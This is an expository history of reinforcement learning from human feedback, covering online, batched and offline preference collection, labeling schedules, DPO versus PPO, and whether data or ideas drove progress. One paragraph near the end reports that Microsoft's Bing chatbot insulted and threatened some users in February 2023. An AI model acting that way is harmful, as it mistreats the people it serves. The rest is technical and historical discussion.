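Comparisons go out of date as a policy trains, because its outputs become less like the ones people judged. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this on four sets of comparisons in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their preference models, which play the same role as reward models, became less accurate as the policy's outputs moved away from those in the models' training data.

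Developers have collected preferences in three ways. In online collection, they gather comparisons of the current policy's outputs throughout training. In batched collection, they gather a large set of comparisons, train a policy against a fixed reward model, and repeat. In offline collection, they gather all the comparisons before they start training the policy. Researchers don't use these terms consistently. OpenAI described its large batches of 2020 as "offline", and Anthropic described its weekly batches as "online".

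### Labels during an Atari run

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested gathering labels only at the start of training, when the policy still acted at random. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A random policy loses points constantly and rarely wins one, so the clips probably taught the reward model a lot about missing the ball and little about getting it past the opponent. These runs used synthetic labels, so human mistakes can't explain the result.

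The full system spread its labels over the run, though not evenly. After T frames of Atari play, it requested labels at a rate roughly proportional to

5 million / (T + 5 million)

The labeling rate falls to about a tenth of its starting level by the end of a 50-million-frame run. By this formula, about 30% of the labels collected during training arrive in the first tenth of the run and about three-quarters in the first half. The early labels matter because a policy trained with a poor reward model can learn bad behavior that later training never corrects. The later labels cover situations that the policy reaches only after its play has improved.

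Contractors could only roughly follow this schedule. They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and could start up to half an hour early or late. Sometimes the server had no clips ready for them. But labeling took only a fraction of the day-long run, so people could easily keep up with the program.

### The 2019 system

Labelers took much longer to judge a summary than a short clip, so Ziegler and colleagues made the training program wait for them. Their system set a target for the number of labels it should have at each point in a run of 2 million episodes. If f is the fraction of the run completed, the share of labels it wanted by then, leaving out an initial set collected beforehand, was

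1 − (1 − f)²

This is 19% after a tenth of the run, 75% at the halfway point and 99% with a tenth left. PPO paused whenever the number of labels fell below the target. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers so they wouldn't run out of work.

Because of this queue, labelers judged slightly old outputs. If nearly all of the 60,000 labels for a summarization run arrived during training, the target number of labels rose at first by 6 for every 100 episodes. Labelers would answer a question at the back of a queue of 1,000 about 17,000 episodes after the policy wrote the summaries. This delay is less than 1% of the run, though it would double by the halfway point.

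The system trained a reward model before PPO began and retrained it 19 times during the run, at equal intervals of new labels. With 60,000 labels, the interval was about 3,000. Each retraining started from the base model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Some questions mixed two outputs from the base model with two from the current policy, which let the researchers see how often labelers preferred the policy's outputs.

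They also trained policies offline, using only labels on the base model's outputs.

| Task | Labels for each model | Labelers preferred the online model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive stories | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive stories | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

Online collection made almost no difference on the style tasks, perhaps because they needed so few labels. It seemed to help on summaries, and the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts instead of 64% and doesn't explain the difference. The 64% figure is better to use because it comes with details of the test (1,024 posts, with three labelers voting on each).

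The size of the benefit is uncertain because each percentage compares one training run with another. On news, the online model also scored about 3 points higher on ROUGE, but Ziegler and colleagues warned that this gap could be largely noise. The labelers' preferences may be noisy too. They preferred the Reddit model trained on half as many labels 60% of the time, which suggests that chance differences between runs could be almost as large as the apparent benefit of online collection.

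This test also couldn't show the main advantage of offline collection, which is more time to check labels. OpenAI had asked Scale for fast answers in every experiment, including the offline ones.

### Three faults and a move to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online collection had been necessary for their best summaries, but they decided to stop using it. They found three faults:

- The software was complicated, because labeling, reward-model training and PPO all ran together. A bug in any one of them broke the whole run.
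- Experiments were hard to debug. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to find a problem, then switch back.
- They found bad labels too late. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers, and drops in quality often went unnoticed until after a run had finished.

They proposed collecting preferences in batches as a compromise. Labelers could take much longer over each batch, and researchers could work on the reward model without running everything else. They cited a 2016 study of dialogue by Li and colleagues, which had found in simulation that online and batched training performed similarly.

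Stiennon and colleagues used this approach in 2020, alternating between sending labelers a large batch and retraining on everything collected so far. They had no systematic plan for which summaries to include and chose what seemed best at the time. The data grew over four generations of reward models, as the published counts show.

| Reward model | Comparisons so far | New sources of summaries |
|---|---|---|
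| 1 | 10,800 | Reddit users and an early supervised model |
| 2 | 41,900 | Better supervised models and best-of-8 sampling |
| 3 | 47,100 | The first PPO policy and more best-of-n sampling |
| 4 | 64,700 | Three policies trained against the third reward model, and more best-of-n sampling |

None of the first 41,900 comparisons included a summary from a PPO policy, and only about 23% of the final total did. But about 69% of the 17,600 comparisons in the last batch included a summary from a PPO policy trained against the third reward model, so labelers could correct that model's errors before the final round of training.

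Such comparisons were also harder to judge. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 85%, when the best labelers compared a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, to about 65%, when the weakest labelers compared two summaries from the same PPO policy. Fresh comparisons can therefore be both more relevant and noisier.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT's collection and training steps could be repeated continuously, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies. A useful assistant therefore didn't require frequent rounds of new comparisons, although more rounds might have made it better. OpenAI later repeated the procedure several times for ChatGPT.

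### Anthropic's weekly cycle

Anthropic collected its last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks, and roughly once a week it replaced the policies that labelers were talking to. Each time, Bai and colleagues added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models, and then trained new policies against them. They did this because their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where there were few examples, and the best current policy could supply more.

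Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which would have limited the variety of the new data. The researchers partly avoided this by using several versions of the policy at once. Their final reward model predicted labelers' choices less accurately as the responses improved: 74% of the time for responses from the original prompted assistant, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for responses from the weekly policies.

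To measure the benefit, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants with identical settings and the same number of comparisons. One learned from 44,000 comparisons of the original assistant's responses. The other learned from a mix of about 15,000 of these, 15,000 best-of-n comparisons and 15,000 from the weekly policies. Labelers clearly preferred the second assistant.

This is better evidence than OpenAI's 2019 comparison because it used a controlled mixture of data and a much stronger model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining. A third of the second assistant's data came from best-of-n sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. The group of workers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved, which may also have made the later labels better.

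Other researchers used a similar cycle outside language. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training for agents that build towers on request, starting from 55,000 recorded episodes. It leaves open how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

### How long each schedule takes

Suppose a project needs 60,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. At two minutes each, a rough estimate from the 2020 project, they would take 2,000 hours. Suppose also that ten labelers each judge summaries for about 33 hours a week, and that checking each batch takes two days. The labelers would finish their comparisons in six weeks. The larger policy in the 2020 project took about 320 GPU-days to train, which would be five days if the project had 64 GPUs.

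In the online schedule, checking and training happen during labeling, and the label targets are the same as in 2019. In the weekly schedule, labelers keep judging the latest finished policy while the next one trains. The table shows the number of days from the first comparison to the finished policy.

| Schedule | 10 labelers | 10 labelers, with checking and training twice as fast | 100 labelers | Complete training runs |
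|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 42 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| Six weekly batches | 49 | 46 | 43 | 6 |
| One batch | 49 | 46 | 11 | 1 |

With ten labelers, labeling takes 42 days, which is most of the time in every schedule. Weekly batches take no longer than a single batch because labeling and training overlap, but they need 1,920 GPU-days instead of 320. The online schedule saves a week, but it ties up 64 GPUs for 42 days to do five days of work, unless other jobs can use them during the pauses.

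Hiring more labelers helps most when there is only one batch. With six batches, the six rounds of checking and training take 42 days however quickly the labels arrive. Faster researchers or more processors could shorten those rounds, but labelers can't compare a new policy's summaries until that policy exists. If labelers stopped work during each training run so that they judged only the newest policy, ten of them would take 84 days to complete the six batches.

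The table leaves out the time needed to recruit and train 90 more labelers and to repeat failed runs. If PPO fails after the labels are collected in a single batch, the researchers can run it again in five days with the same labels. After a failed online run, they may also need new labels, because some of the old ones are for outputs of a broken policy.

Harder judgments would lengthen all these schedules. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, the same ten people would need 30 weeks. Such delays could explain several of the 12 months between OpenAI's two summarization papers, especially since the second project went through four reward models. They are too short to explain most of the five and a half years between the Atari work and ChatGPT.

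### Fresh outputs and fresh labels

Online collection gives the reward model new human judgments and lets the policy learn from its own latest outputs. Tang and colleagues tested the second benefit separately by training two policies without new human labels. One trained directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The other wrote new answers throughout training, and a preference model trained on the same fixed set chose between them. A larger model judged the results in place of people.

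The policy that learned from its own new answers reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers then shuffled all of its answers and trained a fresh policy on them. On three of the datasets, this barely improved on training with the original fixed set. The fresh policy trained on the same answers as the successful one, but their order no longer matched its own progress.

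A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so a policy can apparently learn from slightly old answers. A delay like the 2019 queue's therefore seems tolerable, though the experiment doesn't show how many days old a human comparison can be without doing harm. OpenAI's projects from 2020 to 2022 would have had much of the benefit that Tang and colleagues measured, even with large batches of labels, because PPO always trained on new answers from the current policy.

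Computation can also cause delays. Lambert describes asynchronous training, in which some processors generate answers while others update the policy. This avoids waiting for the slowest answer, but the answers come from a policy several updates old. Training can correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one.

As the policies move apart, a few answers can dominate an update. If 99 answers have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the update is about as noisy as one based on four equally weighted answers. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made smaller updates when this happened, among other changes, and kept training stable with answers up to 128 steps old. Their method deals with delays in computing and doesn't make labelers faster.

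### Getting more from each label

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF systems still collect their preference data once, from fixed policies, and argues that this wastes expensive human feedback. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared offline, batched and online collection on a 9-billion-parameter model. The batched version retrained the reward model and policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, while the online version updated both after every 64. Both did much better than offline collection.

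In the best version, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the system also selected which two to compare, choosing the pair for which the predictions of 100 small reward networks differed most. Christiano and colleagues had tried a similar idea with three reward models and got mixed results. In the newer system, fewer than 20,000 comparisons were enough to match offline collection with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

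Earlier online methods often collapsed partway through training. In this system, an answer with a predicted 60% chance of winning a comparison would normally get a training signal of +0.1, and one with a 40% chance would get −0.1. The researchers added a small positive constant to every signal, so training reinforced good answers slightly more than it suppressed bad ones. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

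*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses comparisons already collected to estimate where the reward is most uncertain, then encourages the policy to try answers there. The method needed less data than competing ones.

Asghari and colleagues simulated their labelers with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could answer immediately. If people produced the same saving at two minutes per comparison, ten labelers could finish in two weeks instead of 20. But each update would have to wait about 13 minutes for them to answer a set of 64 comparisons. Updating this often would also leave researchers almost no time to catch bad labels before the reward model trained on them, which was one of the problems that had led OpenAI to switch to batches.

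## How much was owed to new ideas

While base models grew and OpenAI learned to manage labelers, researchers also made seven main changes to the method between the Atari paper and ChatGPT. Most of the changes came from earlier work, and only some have published tests of what happens without them.

| Change | First used in these projects | Origin | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's 2017 work on robots and games | No published test on these language tasks |
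| KL penalty | GPT-2, 2019 | Borrowed from music generation | Incoherent text |
| Reward model started from a language model | GPT-2, 2019 | Borrowed from text classification | Not tested |
| Policy started from example answers | Atari, 2018 | Borrowed from translation and summarization | Mixed results in 2019 |
| Separate value network | Reddit summaries, 2020 | An engineering choice | Lower reward |
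| Pretraining text mixed into PPO | InstructGPT, 2022 | New here, though reusing old data to prevent forgetting is an older idea | Large losses on some academic tests |
| Dialogue data | Anthropic's assistant and ChatGPT, 2022 | Borrowed from earlier chatbots | Not tested |

The KL penalty has the clearest history. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. They knew the rules captured only part of what makes a melody good, so they kept the network close to what it had learned from real music. Their objective was

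average reward / c − KL divergence from the original network

Multiplying this by c gives the objective OpenAI used in 2019, with c in place of β. Jaques and colleagues had adapted it from KL control, a branch of control theory, and were among the first to apply it to a pretrained neural network. OpenAI replaced the music rules with a reward learned from people. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% per update when the policy had moved too far from the pretrained model.

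Starting from example answers was also an old technique by 2019, used because reinforcement learning on text rarely works from scratch. OpenAI's only direct test of it gave conflicting results: ROUGE scores were best with supervised training first, but labelers preferred the policy that skipped it, which mostly copied text. OpenAI still adopted the supervised start in 2020.

Stiennon and colleagues found that using a separate value network raised reward-model scores. Part of this gain may come from the network's starting point, because a separate network can begin as a copy of the reward model. They didn't ask labelers whether the summaries were also better.

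None of these changes matters as much as the original idea of learning the reward from people. Stiennon and colleagues also tested that idea, by generating up to 2,048 summaries of each post and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they scored summaries with the ROUGE formula instead of a reward model. ROUGE also stopped being useful as the summaries improved. It matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback model.

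### Similar work that paid off less

Several other groups tried to train language systems on human judgments before 2020. In July 2017, a month after the Atari paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* trained a translation system on automatic scores, with errors added to imitate human ratings.

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues trained translation models on about 148,000 one-to-five-star ratings that eBay users had given to translated product titles, but found no significant improvement. The same methods had worked in simulation, so the researchers blamed unreliable ratings. Feedback inferred from users' search behavior did help.

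A follow-up, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), collected fewer ratings with more care. Sixteen university students rated 800 German-to-English translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared translations in pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, the second with the same Bradley-Terry loss as the Atari paper. The table shows the translation system's resulting scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

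| Feedback used in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Human ratings, with no reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on automatic scores for the same translations | 28.2 |
| Automatic score for every new translation | 32.5 |

The reward model roughly doubled the gain from the human ratings, although it had also been trained on 90,000 automatically scored translations from other sources. Replacing the students' ratings with error-free automatic scores added only 0.1 points, but scoring every new translation added more than 4. The main limit in this study was therefore how much a small reward model could learn from 800 examples, rather than the students' mistakes.

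Kreutzer and colleagues also anticipated over-optimization. They made the system mostly choose likely words during training so that it wouldn't produce translations unlike those the reward model had seen. The KL penalty has a similar purpose.

Translation was a poor showcase for the method, though, because human translations of the same kind of text already existed, and training on them directly could raise scores by as much as 7 points. Human feedback is more useful when good examples are lacking or imitating them isn't enough.

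Two 2019 papers dealt with dialogue. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques and a mostly different group of colleagues applied the earlier music method to recorded conversations. They inferred what people liked from cues such as the sentiment of users' messages, instead of asking for comparisons. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock and colleagues had a chatbot ask users what it should have said and trained it to imitate their answers, but it had no reward model to judge new replies.

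Böhm and colleagues came closest to OpenAI's method in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, which appeared in the same month as the GPT-2 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Böhm's group learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a policy. People preferred its summaries to those of a policy trained on ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues saw their project as broader and larger in scale, with large language models as both policy and reward model.

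These projects show that knowing the basic idea wasn't enough to produce a useful assistant. It's unclear which missing part mattered most, because the projects differed from InstructGPT in their base model, the number and kind of labels, the task and the budget. GPT-3 didn't exist yet, so none of these groups had the strong model and lacked only the labels.

OpenAI's history is a better comparison, because some of the same people tried again with better models. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the Atari paper, recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) that Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017. It used LSTMs, the kind of language model most researchers used before transformers, and the results weren't promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018,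 but it took until September 2019, partly because the software for large language models had to be built while other OpenAI staff were still developing GPT-2.

The prototype is good evidence that OpenAI thought of applying RLHF to language two years before it published any results. It is weaker evidence about why the first attempt failed, since Christiano gives no measurements and doesn't say how much human feedback the prototype used.

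### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

Developers can use human judgments without reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002 and Google did with LaMDA. Best-of-n sampling also needs no reinforcement learning, only a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model to reach that reward.

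PPO did improve OpenAI's model, since labelers preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version 73% of the time. But PPO's reward model also learned from the outputs people rejected, so this doesn't show whether the gain came from reinforcement learning or from that extra information.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, uses that information without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π ∝ ρ · e^(r/β), and has three steps:

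1. Solve the formula for the reward. This gives r = β log(π/ρ) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt.
2. Subtract the reward of the rejected answer B from that of the chosen answer A. The constant cancels, leaving a gap of β log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π(B)/ρ(B)).
3. Put this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on it directly.

If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the reward gap is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.69. The model then predicts that people will prefer the chosen answer 67% of the time, and the loss falls from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.41. The model serves as its own reward model, and training doesn't require generating new answers.

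When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Reddit summaries with GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO. Later studies mostly favored PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO did better on every task they tried, including competitive programming. They also showed that DPO can raise the probability of answers unlike any in the comparison data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues found a smaller advantage for PPO, at most 2.5% on math and 1.2% on general tasks. They found that better comparison data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

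These results suggest that PPO is somewhat better but not essential. Its advantage probably comes from training a policy on its own new answers. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained this way did better than policies trained on a fixed set of answers. DPO can gain some of this advantage if developers collect new comparisons between rounds of training.

### Would a shortcut have saved time?

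Researchers could have derived DPO several years earlier. Ziegler and colleagues published the formula for the best policy in 2019 and used it to estimate how much reward their policies were missing. Jaques and colleagues had used a version of it for individual musical notes in 2016. The rest of the derivation requires a short piece of algebra and a loss function that OpenAI was already using for its reward models.

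DPO would have helped most between 2017 and 2019. A small team could have tested it without building a system to run PPO or risking problems with a separate value network. But the team would still have needed labelers to compare outputs from a model that could write. If the team had trained only on comparisons of GPT-2's first outputs, the work would also have resembled the offline experiments of 2019, in which the model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

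OpenAI had PPO working well by 2020, so a simpler algorithm would have saved it less work. It also trained text-davinci-002, released eight months before ChatGPT, with a method even simpler than DPO. The difficulty of reinforcement learning therefore probably didn't delay a chatbot in 2022. DPO might have saved OpenAI some months of engineering, and it would have made more difference to smaller groups that couldn't get PPO to work.

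### Data as the main cause

The AI researcher Jack Morris argues in a 2025 essay, reprinted by Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI*, that advances in AI come mainly from new sources of data. He lists four breakthroughs and a source for each: labeled photographs for image recognition, web text for language models, human judgments for RLHF, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers for reasoning models. He argues that the methods mostly date from the 1990s or earlier.

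His evidence includes an attempt to replace the transformer, the design behind most language models. After researchers spent about a year adjusting a different design, it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. If one design can replace another, the data probably sets the limit on performance. An OpenAI researcher posting as jbetker (2023) reached a similar view in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after training many models and noticing how closely they approximated their training data.

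Morris dates RLHF, "to my knowledge", to the InstructGPT paper of 2022, but that is almost five years too late. The error matters to his argument because it makes the data and the success seem to arrive together. OpenAI collected more human choices for each of its main summarization models in 2019 than it did rankings for InstructGPT, yet those earlier models mostly copied from the text they were summarizing.

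The argument is stronger if "new data" means the variety of requests rather than the human judgments. InstructGPT learned from customers' instructions on many subjects, and even its supervised version beat models trained on far more academic examples. The eBay study also supports a weaker form of Morris's view, since the system learned nothing useful from a large collection of careless ratings.

But new data doesn't fully replace new ideas. A comparison records only that one answer is better than another, and a language model can't learn from that by predicting the next word. The reward model made this kind of data usable. Morris recognizes this when he says that each breakthrough "enabled us to learn from a new data source."

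### What would have happened without the early work

Christiano wrote his 2023 post partly to answer people who thought RLHF had sped up dangerous AI development. He argued that it had little effect on timing, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became commercially important. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

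He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. The difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 seemed modest to him. He attributed more of ChatGPT's effect to the chat format, easy access and the fact that most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He also thought Schulman's team would have moved to language models after GPT-3 even without the earlier RLHF work, and would have used RLHF or something equally good.

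One critic replied that reinforcement learning was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but ChatGPT also had a stronger base model. The critic had a better objection, that companies care about preventing bad answers as well as producing good ones. Supervised training might do nearly as well as reinforcement learning on an average question but worse when users try to provoke the model. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. But the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess, and another reader argued that the training had just been poor, since LaMDA and text-davinci-002 didn't share some of its faults.

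The critic also doubted that other companies would have developed RLHF independently. The three assistants of 2022 are weak evidence that RLHF was inevitable, because the laboratories that built them shared people and ideas. The academic work is better evidence, because researchers in translation, dialogue and summarization were already trying to train systems on human judgments by 2019. But some of them had read the Atari paper, and Kreutzer and colleagues took their comparison loss from it.

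The early work may have mattered most by changing what researchers thought was practical. Christiano recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI this way would take too much expensive human feedback. The Atari project then got useful results from about five hours of labeling per game. Without that project, others would probably have discovered within a few years that the method was practical, because the eBay and translation studies were already testing how much a system could learn from human ratings. They would have had time to do so, because GPT-3, a model that could make good use of the discovery, did not appear until mid-2020.
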